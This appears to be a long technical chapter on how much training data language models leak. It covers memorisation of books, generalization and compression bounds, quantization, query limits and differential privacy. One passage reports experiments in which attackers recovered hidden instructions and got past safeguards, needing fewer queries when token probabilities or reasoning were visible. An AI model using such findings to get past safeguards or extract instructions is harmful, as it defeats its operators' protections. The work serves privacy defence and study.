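A limit on a model's total capacity does not rule out its storing any particular part of the training data. At two bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens takes 200,000 bits, and 3.6 gigabytes would hold about 144,000 such novels. A random 16-digit number takes only 53 bits, and the answer to a yes-or-no question about the training distribution takes at most one. Showing that a given secret is absent would require showing that the model used its capacity for other things.

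Experiments on real books confirm how uneven memorisation can be. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book, calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50, and counted the passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. Llama 3.1 70B reached this threshold for about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books.

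The results varied widely between books. The same model gave a probability of at least 1% to continuations covering 91% of the text of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and at least 50% to continuations covering 43%. For the novel *Sandman Slim*, the figures were 0.38% and 0.12%. Cooper and colleagues then gave the model only the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and repeatedly fed its own output back to it, with a short program supplying the chapter headings. The model produced almost the entire book, with a similarity to the original of 0.992, where 1 means identical.

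Such results need a control, because a model can sometimes be made to produce text that was not in its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a procedure that got Llama 2 13B to produce a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training. The paper therefore counts a passage as memorised only if the model assigns it a higher probability than comparable text from outside the training data. Cooper and colleagues ran a similar control with four books published after Llama 3.1's training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to their threshold, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the *Harry Potter* result.

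These measurements are more likely to miss memorised text than to overstate it. Prompts of 50 tokens could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, while prompts of 800 tokens could extract nearly 80% from the same weights.

Repetition explains some of the unevenness. Popular books and famous passages appear many times on the internet. Tan and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by planting random eight-digit identifiers, each with 26.4 bits of entropy, in a small fine-tuning dataset. After three passes over the data, the adapter had stored on average 4.5 bits of an identifier that occurred once, 18.9 bits of one that occurred four times, and 23.8 bits of one that occurred 16 times. In the last case, the remaining 2.6 bits of uncertainty are equivalent to about six equally likely candidates.

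In all three cases, the adapter had 2.2 million parameters, enough to store over 4 million bits even at 2 bits per parameter. When Tan and colleagues trained the same kind of adapter on 2,000 addition problems, it stored only about 193 bits specific to those examples. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers that the model itself produces, it reached the same accuracy and stored about 57 bits. Reinforcement learning stored nothing measurable about the planted secrets, because the model rarely or never guessed them, so it received almost no reward. For a dataset this small, the training method and the number of repetitions affected leakage far more than the capacity did.

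A model can still memorise some records more than others when each occurs only once. In a model that Morris and colleagues trained on about 260,000 short web passages, most of the 20 most memorised passages contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew text, which was rare in the dataset. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from its first token. General knowledge of English doesn't help the model predict such a passage, so storing it saves many bits.

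Small models, by contrast, tend not to learn rare facts in a very large corpus. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 93 open-weight models questions on subjects from well known to very obscure. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, and the most obscure facts required the largest models. The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of rarity. The Japanese passage had unusual wording, but the model saw it as often as any other passage. An obscure fact may look ordinary but occur too seldom for a small model to learn it.

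Li uses this relationship in reverse to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. The estimates rest on a statistical pattern across models of known size, and the 90% prediction interval extends a factor of about three in either direction. The bound that can be proved is weaker, because a model shown to store F bits needs at least F/16 parameters at 16-bit precision. Dividing F by 2 or 3.6 instead gives a larger number, but assumes that nobody has found a more efficient way to store facts.

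## Does compression limit what can leak?

A model that compresses its training data well has found patterns in it. We can conclude that the model has kept little of the data itself only if the model also has a short description, and even then it can reveal a great deal about the source of the data. A separate approach is to shrink a trained model, by rounding its weights or deleting some of them, to remove what it has memorised. In recent experiments, rounding to 8 bits removed almost nothing, and rounding to 4 bits left most memorised passages intact in the largest model tested.

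### What a good compressor keeps

Suppose a coin lands heads 30% of the time, and we want to store the results of 10,000 flips. Storing one bit per flip takes 10,000 bits. A two-part code is shorter: the first part gives the coin's bias, and the second uses that bias to encode the flips. Once the bias is known, each flip has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so the second part takes about 8,810 bits and saves about 1,190.

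The first part takes about 7 bits. Seven bits can distinguish 128 values, so the rounding error is at most 0.4 percentage points, which is about how much the share of heads in 10,000 flips varies by chance. Storing the exact number of heads would take 13 bits but would shorten the second part by at most about half a bit.

The 7 bits about the source therefore save about 170 times as many bits as they take up. Storing particular flips saves nothing overall, because the first hundred results take about 88 bits to store in the model and shorten the rest of the encoding by the same 88 bits. A compressor with little room therefore stores the bias rather than the flips. If 55% of the hospital's patients are women, storing that share takes about 7 bits and shortens the encoding of the 15,000 patients' sexes by about 108 bits. Good compression thus favours facts about the data as a whole, which are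 the kind that property inference recovers.

Repeated details are an exception. If a patient's 40-bit number appears in ten dialogues, storing it once takes 40 bits and can save almost 400, so a good compressor keeps it.

The total length of the code does not show how much the model leaks. A model that stored every flip would take about 8,820 bits and leave nothing for the second part to encode, which gives the same total as before. What limits leakage is L(W), the length of the model's own description. If the coding scheme was fixed before anyone saw the data, the average description cannot be shorter than the entropy of the weights, so

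I(S;W) ≤ H(W) ≤ average L(W).

### Information and generalization

Learning theorists study I(S;W) for a different reason. Models usually do better on their training records than on new records from the same source, and the difference is called the generalization gap. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that

|average gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W)/n),

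where n is the number of records and the information is in nats. The theorem assumes that the records come independently from one distribution. It also assumes that the loss, or penalty for a bad prediction, is "σ-subgaussian" for every fixed model, which roughly means that large deviations are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For a loss between 0 and 1, σ = 1/2 is always enough.

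A model chosen without using the records would do equally well, on average, on those records and on new ones. A gap can appear only if training fits the model to its particular records, which requires information about them. Suppose the hospital trains a yes-or-no classifier on its 15,000 dialogues and the weights hold 300 nats (about 430 bits) about them. The average gap in error rate is then at most 10 percentage points. With the 16 billion bits that a billion 16-bit weights could hold, the formula gives a useless limit of about 60,000 percentage points, since the gap can never exceed 100.

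The theorem also gives a lower bound on the information in the weights. If the average gap is 5 points on 15,000 records, the weights must hold at least 75 nats, or about 108 bits. Because Xu and Raginsky treat the distribution as fixed, these bits are about the particular records and are part of I(S;W|P). Information about the distribution creates no gap, so a model that generalizes perfectly may still reveal the share of women in the population.

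Good generalization does not show that the records are safe, either. If someone copies a patient's 40-bit number into parts of the weights that do not affect predictions, the generalization gap stays the same and the weights leak 40 more bits. Mutual information can even be infinite for a harmless model when the data are continuous and training involves no randomness, as *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) notes. For example, the exact average of many blood-pressure readings is a sensible prediction for the next patient, but in theory its endless decimals carry infinite information about the readings.

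Conditional mutual information is always finite. It pairs each training record with a fresh one and measures how much the model reveals about which record in each pair was used for training, so it is at most one bit per pair. It can still be large when the generalization gap is small. Attias and colleagues constructed problems in which, for some data distribution, every accurate learner lets an adversary identify a large share of the training records. Sefidgaran and colleagues showed that randomly projecting any model for such a problem onto far fewer dimensions and adding noise produces a model with nearly the same average generalization gap, but from which an adversary cannot reliably identify the training records. The earlier theorem covers only models of bounded size, so it does not apply to the new model.

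"No reliable trace" means that an adversary cannot recognise many training records without also wrongly claiming many fresh ones. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) shows that if the conditional mutual information grows more slowly than the number of records, an adversary who claims 30% of the training records must, with almost the same probability, also claim nearly 30% of the fresh ones.

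### Short descriptions of language models

Nobody can compute I(S;W) directly for a large language model, so researchers use the length of a description instead. A standard result from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory, is that with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ Δ √((L(W) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where the loss has range Δ and n counts independent training examples. Language models have far more parameters than training documents, which makes a useful bound hard to obtain. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), early bounds that treated whole documents as examples needed more than 100-fold compression, which crippled the models. Later work used versions of the bound that count tokens.

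*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) achieves much shorter descriptions by compressing the training process. A teacher model learns from real data. A student model generates candidate texts, and a selection rule picks one so that, overall, the picks follow the teacher's distribution. The student then trains on the selected text. Anyone with the student's starting weights and random seed can regenerate the candidates, so a description of the student needs only the list of selections. Each selection takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student. Once the two agree, further selections take very few bits, however random the text is.

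For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the descriptions were about 1 bit per parameter. That averages 0.05 bits per training token, or 25 bits for a 500-token document, compared with the 400 bits that the storage limit for 16-bit weights would allow. Larger models needed fewer bits to reach the same loss. Repeated training on the same data made the descriptions longer. With 100 million tokens, the generalization bound was best after about one pass and then worsened. This method would therefore be a poor fit for the hospital's small dataset if fine-tuning took many passes.

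The description determines the student's weights, so its length also limits what they can leak. However, the 25 bits are only an average, and the limit does not cover the teacher. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) makes a similar objection to quantization-based bounds, which hold for the compressed model but not necessarily for the original. The hospital could benefit from such a limit by releasing only the student.

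### When accuracy requires irrelevant detail

A model that ignores its training data has no generalization gap and leaks nothing, but it is useless. On some tasks, a model must store irrelevant detail to be accurate. In one task that Brown and colleagues analysed, each record is a string of d bits from one of many clusters. Each cluster fixes the bits at a few positions, and the rest are random. The learner must name the cluster of a new record, often after seeing only one example from that cluster.

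Suppose records have 10,000 bits, a cluster fixes 400 of them, and a learner has seen one example from the cluster. A new record from the cluster matches that example at about 5,200 positions, while an unrelated record matches at about 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 50. A learner that kept the whole example can easily tell the two apart. If it kept only 625 bits, chosen at random, it would expect about 325 matches for a record from the cluster and 312 for an unrelated one, with a standard deviation of about 12, and would be right only about 69% of the time. The other 9,600 bits of the example are random and carry no information about the cluster, but the learner can't tell which bits those are from one example.

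The lower bound that Brown and colleagues proved for I(S;W|P), a constant fraction of all nd bits, assumes that:

- the learner knows how clusters arise but not which ones it will face
- the clusters are independent of each other
- a constant fraction of the records are the only examples of their cluster
- the learner's error is within a small constant of the best possible for that amount of data.

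When there are as many equally common clusters as records, about 37% of the records are the only example from their cluster. In experiments on synthetic data, attacks that could only query the trained classifiers recovered over 97% of the bits in such records on average. A model's description length limits the information it holds, so the theorem also implies that compressing a model far enough in these tasks must reduce its accuracy.

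Feldman and colleagues studied how the requirement changes with more examples per cluster. Their learner only has to distinguish records in a cluster from unrelated ones, with an error rate below a fixed level under one half. The proof uses a "strong" data processing inequality. A new record resembles the training examples only weakly, so at most a small fraction ρ of the information the model stores about those examples is also about the new record. To make useful predictions, the model needs a constant amount c of information about the new record, so it must store at least c/ρ in total. The proof then subtracts the information the model holds about the source.

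For bell-shaped clusters in d dimensions, spaced so that one example is just enough to learn from, ρ is about n/d, where n is now the number of examples from the cluster. The model must therefore hold on the order of d/n bits of excess detail. In the cluster task of Brown and colleagues, the requirement falls much faster, roughly as d/4ⁿ, because each new example shows that about half of the remaining random positions are irrelevant. Feldman and colleagues found simple learners that nearly match these limits, so the limits are nearly exact over the range of n they cover.

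It is less certain how far this applies to language models. Feldman and colleagues argue that natural data contain many rare clusters and language models have to recognise them from a few examples. That makes the mechanism plausible, although real text does not meet the proofs' assumptions. Brown and colleagues expect weaker versions of their result to hold without independence, but they did not prove any.

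### Shrinking a trained model

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning removes some of the weights. If neither step uses the training data again, the data processing inequality guarantees that the smaller model holds no more information about those data than the original did, though it could hold almost as much. Rounding the hospital's model from 16 to 4 bits per weight lowers its storage limit to 4 billion bits, which is still more than 30 times the information in all the dialogues.

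Sasi (2026), in *Bits and Memories*, measured how much memorised text three models from the open Pythia family could still reproduce after rounding. Each model received the first 32 tokens of 64-token passages that the models were known to have memorised, and had to produce the next 32 exactly. Sasi also measured perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, to check whether rounding had simply broken the model. The 4-bit results below are for NF4, a common format.

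| Model size | Memorised passages kept at 8 bits | Memorised passages kept at 4 bits | Perplexity increase at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 97% | 39% | 41% |
| 410 million | 97% | 27% | 73% |
| 1 billion | 99.5% | 72% | 4% |

Rounding damaged exact recall more than general ability, but in the largest model most of the memorised passages survived. Two other 4-bit methods preserved 55% and 60% of them. Sasi concludes that larger models keep more of what they memorised. The evidence for this trend is weak, because it comes from only three models and the share of passages that survived fell before it rose. The test also counts a passage as lost if a single token is wrong. In the 410-million-parameter model, the correct part of the continuation shrank from about 28 tokens to 12 on average, so some "lost" passages were still partly exposed.

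Sasi did not test property inference. However, the 4% rise in perplexity means that the largest model needed only 0.06 more bits per token to encode ordinary text, so it kept nearly all its information about the distribution. Because rounding changed the predictions so little, it is unlikely to hide the share of women in the training data.

Quantization seems to protect better against membership inference. Sasi cites 2025 studies by Haque and colleagues on code models and by Zhang and colleagues on image classifiers, in which attacks became less successful at lower precision, possibly because membership attacks often depend on small differences in a model's scores. Rounding can blur those differences, while a firmly memorised passage can survive some noise. Sasi also cites a 2026 study by Li and colleagues in which compression increased leakage under some forms of access. This is compatible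 with the data processing inequality, because an observer who can query both the original and the compressed model may learn more than from either one alone.

*Pruning as a Defense* (2025) reports that simple pruning methods reduced how much training text language models could reproduce. As with quantization, a lower extraction rate shows only that one attack recovered less. Compression can also undo an earlier protection, since quantizing a model sometimes restores content that unlearning had seemed to remove.

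## Do limits on queries and outputs bound what an observer learns?

A hospital that keeps its model's weights secret and sells access by the query can limit the information in each answer and the number of answers a customer gets. Together, these limits cap the information that leaves the model. The cap can protect a long secret, such as a patient's 40-bit number, but it seldom protects a one-bit fact, such as whether women make up 50% or 55% of the patients, because a useful service gives out far more than one bit.

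### The interface as a channel

In information theory, a channel is anything that turns an input into an output, possibly with random errors. Here the input is the training set and the output is whatever the service returns. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. A customer would have to read nearly a billion tokens before this limit exceeded the 16 billion bits that the hospital's weights can hold, so for a light user the output limit is much tighter than the storage limit. But a 500-token answer can carry 8,300 bits, enough for a complete dialogue.

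For several answers, the chain rule gives the total:

I(S;Y₁,…,Yₙ) = I(S;Y₁) + I(S;Y₂|Y₁) + … + I(S;Yₙ|Y₁,…,Yₙ₋₁).

Each term measures only the information an answer adds to the earlier ones. The prompts add no information, because the observer writes them knowing only the earlier answers. If the service always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeating a prompt adds no information either.

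Adding up what each answer reveals alone can underestimate what the answers reveal together. Suppose a model's weights store the result of a random coin toss. One answer gives a secret bit, inverted if the coin landed heads, and another gives the result of the toss. Neither answer alone reveals anything about the secret bit, but together they reveal it completely.

### Maximal leakage

Mutual information can rank two leaks in the wrong order. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) discusses an example that fits the patient's 40-bit number. One system reveals the whole number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise reveals only that it is not. Another always reveals the first six bits. The mutual information is 5.2 bits for the first system and 6 bits for the second, yet an observer can guess the full number one time in eight from the first and one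 time in 17 billion from the second.

Issa and colleagues propose maximal leakage instead. Take any secret that depends on the training set, and divide the best chance of guessing it after seeing the output by the best chance beforehand. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest such ratio over all possible secrets. It has a simple formula:

L(S→Y) = log₂ Σ_y max_s P(y|s).

The leakage is the base-2 logarithm of a sum with one term for each possible output, namely the highest probability that any training set gives that output. In the example, the leakage is 37 bits for the system that sometimes reveals everything and 6 bits for the other, so the more dangerous system has the higher leakage. Each term is at most 1, so an output with N possible values leaks at most log₂ N bits.

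Maximal leakage suits a hospital that does not know which secret an observer wants or what the observer already knows. Issa and colleagues proved that the limit stays the same if the observer makes several guesses, accepts a near miss, or chooses what to guess only after seeing the output. Under a cap of 1 bit of mutual information, Fano's inequality allowed a 15% chance of guessing a four-digit PIN. A single yes-or-no answer has a maximal leakage of at most 1 bit, which limits that chance to 2 in 10,000. After 20 such answers, the chance of guessing a patient's 40-bit number is at most about one in a million.

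Maximal leakage is still an average over outputs. If a model exposes the 40-bit number in one run out of a thousand, maximal leakage is about 30 bits and mutual information is 0.04 bits, but an observer of that run learns all 40 bits. *Pointwise* maximal leakage measures how much one particular output increases the probability of guessing correctly. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) compares it with the average version.

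Maximal leakage is too pessimistic when each answer gives only weak evidence about a yes-or-no fact. Suppose each answer describes one patient, who is a woman with probability 50% or 55% depending on that fact. The maximal leakage per answer is log₂(0.55 + 0.50), or 0.07 bits, while the mutual information is 0.0018 bits. After 15 answers the leakages add up to more than 1 bit, so the bound does not rule out certainty, even though the best possible observer would be right only about 58% of the time.

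### From bits to queries

Mutual information gives a better count of queries in such cases, by way of Fano's inequality. Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2022), in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, use its exact form. If a target T has M possible values and an observer who sees Y guesses wrongly with probability ε, then

H(T|Y) ≤ h(ε) + ε log₂(M − 1),

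where h(ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. To correct the guess, someone would first have to say whether it is wrong, which takes h(ε) bits on average. Only if it is wrong would they also have to say which of the other M − 1 values is right.

If each answer adds at most I bits about T, then n answers leave at least H(T) − nI bits of uncertainty. Combining the two inequalities gives

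**n ≥ (H(T) − h(ε) − ε log₂(M − 1)) / I.**

*Active sequential hypothesis testing* (Naghshvar and Javidi, 2012) explains bounds of this kind as the uncertainty an observer must remove divided by the most one observation can remove. The bound holds even if the observer chooses each question based on earlier answers.

An observer must remove 37.7 bits of uncertainty to learn the patient's 40-bit number with a 5% chance of error. That takes at least 38 yes-or-no answers or three tokens of free text. Learning a yes-or-no fact that is equally likely to be true or false, with the same chance of error, takes only 0.71 bits, so under the bound one yes-or-no answer or one token could be enough.

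### A proposed law for attacks on language models

In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) claim a different lower bound, that an attacker who tolerates an error probability of ε needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries, whatever the target.

The proposed law cannot hold in general. Suppose the service truthfully answers whether women are a majority of the hospital's patients, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The answer carries 1 bit, and one query settles the question without error. For ε = 1%, the proposed law would require 6.6 queries, and the number would grow without limit as ε approached zero. The Fano bound requires at least 0.92 queries, which is consistent with one query being enough.

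The last step of Kaneko and Baldwin's proof is wrong. They start from Fano's inequality, which implies that nI is at least H(T) minus the remaining uncertainty. They bound that uncertainty by log₂(1/ε) and conclude that nI ≥ log₂(1/ε). But these steps imply only that nI ≥ H(T) − log₂(1/ε), which becomes weaker as ε shrinks.

For targets with K equally likely values, they also derive a sound bound, ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1)/I. When K is large enough, this bound is much stricter than the proposed law and implies it. For the 40-bit number at 5% error, it requires 37 bits, whereas log₂(1/ε) is 4.3 bits.

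A factor of log(1/ε) does appear when every answer is weak evidence. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) gives the number of observations needed to tell two distributions apart, up to constant factors. When the two are equally likely beforehand, this number is proportional to log(1/ε) divided by the Hellinger divergence, 1 − Σ√(pq), where p and q are the probabilities the two distributions give to each outcome. The theorem requires this divergence to be small. Naghshvar and Javidi likewise add a logarithmic term to their Fano bound only by assuming that no single observation can settle the question, and a truthful yes-or-no answer violates that assumption.

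Kaneko and Baldwin also tested their law on seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1. The attacker tried to recover hidden instructions, get past safeguards, or restore text that a model had supposedly unlearned. The attacker always saw the model's text and, in some tests, also saw its token probabilities, its written reasoning, or both. Kaneko and Baldwin used a neural network to estimate how much this information revealed about whether the attack had succeeded.

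For attacks that adapted to the model's replies, the number of queries needed for success was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leakage. On logarithmic scales, each model's average slope was between −1.03 and −0.97, where −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the queries. Attacks that did not adapt showed no such pattern, with slopes from −0.32 to 0.26. Success took about a thousand queries with text alone, about a hundred with token probabilities, and a few dozen with the full reasoning.

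These slopes do not favour the proposed law over the Fano bound, because both predict an inverse relation at a fixed error rate. The experiments also measured whether attacks succeed, which can change from one attempt to the next, rather than whether an attacker learns a fixed fact. An attack that gets a harmful answer 1% of the time takes about a hundred tries on average, even if the attacker learns nothing from them. The results are good evidence that attacks need fewer queries when outputs are richer, but weaker evidence about how many queries it takes to learn a fact about the training data.

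### Telling 50% from 55%

Suppose the hospital's model writes messages from imaginary patients, and that women write them exactly as often as in the training data. An observer collects n messages and guesses 55% if more than 52.5% come from women. The margin is 2.5 points, compared with one point when the candidates were 50% and 52%, so by the same calculation 95% accuracy requires

n = (1.645 × 0.5/0.025)² ≈ 1,080.

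An observer who stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough needs about half as many messages on average. The table compares these numbers with the results of the two formulas, using 0.0018 bits per message.

| Accuracy | Fano lower bound | Average when stopping early | Fixed number of messages | Kaneko and Baldwin's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 104 | 110 | 180 | 1,110 |
| 95% | 395 | 530 | 1,080 | 2,390 |
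| 99% | 508 | 900 | 2,160 | 3,670 |

The proposed law also fails as a lower bound here, although every message is weak evidence. Kaneko and Baldwin use the early-stopping test to argue that an attacker can reach their bound, but at 95% accuracy the test needs less than a quarter of the queries the bound requires. Their argument treats mutual information as if it were the average KL divergence between the two distributions of answers. In this example the KL divergence is four times the mutual information, and dividing by it instead gives about 600 messages, close to the true average of 530.

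The Fano bound is valid but becomes loose at high accuracy. It never rises above 553 messages, because the calculation uses the full 0.0018 bits for every message, even though later messages mostly confirm what the observer already believes.

An observer who accepts a small advantage needs far fewer messages, about 26 to be right 60% of the time. In this example, halving a small advantage cuts the number of messages to a quarter, but *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model* (2026) notes that for small advantages the number needed depends on more than the Hellinger divergence.

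The number of messages an observer needs also depends on the observer's prior beliefs. Suppose a rare disease affects either none of the patients or 1% of them, and the model mirrors this exactly. An observer who thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that such patients exist needs about 230 messages to bring the overall error down to 1 in 10,000. An observer who thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that there are none needs about 920 messages to reach the same error, because evidence of absence builds up slowly, whereas one patient with the disease proves that such patients exist. Pensia and colleagues use the same kind of example to show that the required number can depend on which possibility is the unlikely one.

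Real models can come close to matching their training data. Huang and colleagues found an error of just under two points for Llama-3 trained on whole dialogues when they used 500 messages, and sampling error alone would average about 1.8 points. With all 6,000 samples, the measured error was 1.1 points but sampling error would average only about half a point, so the model's own share probably differed slightly from the share in its data.

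More samples do not remove that kind of bias. When Pythia was trained on answers only, the estimate missed the true share of 30% by 47 points, despite the same 6,000 samples. The word-frequency attack handles this bias better, but it used about 100,000 generated texts for each of its three prompts, so a query limit would hinder it much more than it would hinder simple counting.

Changing the share of women in the outputs does not necessarily remove the information either. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, two versions of that defence raised the error of the word-frequency attack from 3.3 points to 6.9 and 8.2. Always guessing 50% would have given an error of about 13 points, so the outputs still revealed something about the true share.

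### Hiding probabilities and rationing answers

If the service shows token probabilities, the observer may not need to sample at all. Suppose the model has to continue "I am a 40-year-old", and its probabilities for "woman" and "man" match the training data. One query then shows whether the share of women is 50% or 55%. With text alone, the observer needs about 1,080 samples to distinguish the two. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes the attack take many more queries, but an observer who can make enough of them can still estimate the probabilities as precisely as they like.

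A query limit gives a guarantee if the hospital can prove an upper bound on what each answer reveals. If no answer carries more than 0.0018 bits about the share, an observer needs at least 395 answers to reach 95% accuracy. The bound is hard to prove because it must hold for every prompt, including the most revealing one. If the observer asks for ten independent patients in each answer, 108 answers reveal as much as 1,080 answers with one patient each.

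Shortening the answers does not solve this, because even a yes-or-no answer can reveal the whole fact. Pensia and colleagues also found that when observers must compress each observation into one of a few possible messages, well-chosen compression raises the number of observations needed by at most a roughly logarithmic factor. Adding noise to predictions, as PAC privacy does, can provably limit what each answer reveals, but it makes the answers less accurate.

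Without such a limit, the hospital can only set a small allowance, which conflicts with ordinary use. A doctor who generates 20 patient messages a day to train students would collect 1,080 in 54 days. A limit per customer also fails if customers share what they receive, because a hundred people with eleven messages each have enough between them.

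## What does differential privacy bound, and how is the bound computed?

Query limits protect the hospital only while it controls access to its model. Differential privacy (DP) instead limits leakage by adding random noise during training, so that the finished weights are almost equally likely with or without any one record. This limit applies to everyone who has the weights, however many queries they make. Its strength depends on two numbers, ε and δ, and on what counts as one record.

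### The definition

Two training sets are neighbours if they differ in one record. In the form that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set E of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

If δ is zero, no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with a record as without it. By Bayes' rule, e^ε is then also the largest factor by which seeing the model can change an observer's odds that the record was used. This factor is 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1 and about 3,000 for ε = 8.

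The δ allows for rare failures. A procedure that published each record with probability δ, and did nothing else, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With 15,000 dialogues and δ = 1/15,000, it would publish one dialogue on average. Abadi and colleagues therefore prefer δ to be smaller than one divided by the number of records.

Some definitions of "neighbour" allow the addition or removal of a record, while others allow the replacement of one record by another. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so ε = 1 under the add-or-remove definition guarantees only ε = 2 under the replacement definition. Two values of ε are comparable only under the same definition.

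### What counts as one record

According to *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (2018), the two most common choices for the protected unit are a single training example and everything that one user contributed. For a language model, an example is often a fixed-length sequence, which need not correspond to a single document.

Suppose one of the hospital's patients mentions an HIV diagnosis in ten separate dialogues. If the unit is a dialogue and ε = 1, the presence of any one dialogue can change an observer's odds by a factor of at most 2.7. For all ten together, the limit is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the guarantee barely protects the diagnosis. If the unit is a patient, ε = 1 limits the factor to 2.7 for all ten dialogues combined. This requires more noise, because the noise has to hide the patient's entire contribution.

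Google's VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, has a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 2 for each training sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many. They recommend applying the guarantee to each user instead of each sequence when the data show who wrote each text.

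According to the technical report, also titled *VaultGemma* (2025), preprocessing splits long documents across sequences and packs short ones together. It also samples some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. If a document appears as seven identical sequences, the general rule for groups allows a factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. More detailed accounting might give a smaller factor, but the ε = 2 guarantee does not extend to the whole document.

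### Training with noise

Abadi and colleagues' method, DP-SGD, is a modified form of stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. It relies on gradients. An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that shows how changing each weight would change the model's error on that example. Suppose the hospital uses the settings from one of their calculations. Each training step then works as follows:

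1. Sampling: the trainer includes each dialogue in the batch independently with probability q = 1%, which gives about 150 of the 15,000.
2. Clipping: the trainer computes a separate gradient for each dialogue in the batch. If its length exceeds a fixed limit C, the trainer scales it down to C.
3. Noise: the trainer adds up the clipped gradients, then adds a random number to each coordinate of the sum. These numbers come from a bell curve with standard deviation σC, where σ, the noise multiplier, is 4.
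4. Update: the trainer divides the result by 150 and moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction, which tends to reduce the error.

Clipping prevents any one dialogue from shifting the sum by more than C, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. Sampling makes detection harder still, because a given dialogue is left out of 99% of the steps and an observer does not know which ones. The useful signal grows with the batch size while the noise stays the same, so DP-SGD works best with very large batches.

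The proof applies only to the sampling method it assumes. Abadi and colleagues assume independent sampling, but note that programmers usually shuffle the data and split it into equal batches. VaultGemma's developers sampled at random, then padded or trimmed each batch to a fixed size, and used privacy accounting designed for that procedure.

### Adding up the steps

Each training step may leak a little information, and the simplest way to bound the total, called basic composition, is to add up the steps' ε and δ values. For 10,000 steps with ε = 0.01 each, this gives ε = 100, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful protection.

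That sum assumes the worst case at every step. The privacy loss of a result is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the record to its probability without it. The loss is positive at steps whose results suggest the record was present, and negative at steps whose results suggest it was absent. These losses partly cancel, so over many small steps the total typically grows with the square root of the number of steps.

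Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, use this in a definition called zero-concentrated DP. It limits the Rényi divergence between the distributions of results, P and Q, for two neighbouring training sets:

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) ln Σ P(w)^α Q(w)^(1−α) ≤ ρα for every α > 1.

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence, the average privacy loss. Larger values of α give more weight to rare results with a large loss. The values of ρ for successive steps simply add up. A step with privacy parameter ε and δ = 0 has ρ of at most ε²/2, and a total ρ converts back to

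ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

For the same 10,000 steps, ρ is 10,000 × 0.01²/2 = 0.5. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the total is ε = 0.5 + 2√(0.5 × 11.5) ≈ 5.3. Basic composition gave ε = 100 for the same training and noise.

Rényi DP uses the same divergence but sets a separate limit for each α, which suits DP-SGD better. It developed from Abadi and colleagues' moments accountant. For the hospital's settings, with 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best earlier composition theorem gave ε = 9.34 and the moments accountant gave ε = 1.26.

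Numerical accountants compute the distribution of the total privacy loss. In *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021) divide the possible losses of each step into small intervals and combine the steps with a fast Fourier transform, a standard method for finding the distribution of a sum. Their upper and lower bounds on ε are nearly equal.

The exact ε can be computed when every step uses all the data and adds Gaussian noise. Suppose there are 10,000 such steps, each with σ = 100. The total ρ is again 0.5, which converts to ε = 5.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵. However, together these steps reveal exactly as much as a single step with σ = 1, for which the exact formula gives ε = 4.4. The first figure is higher because the conversion uses only ρ.

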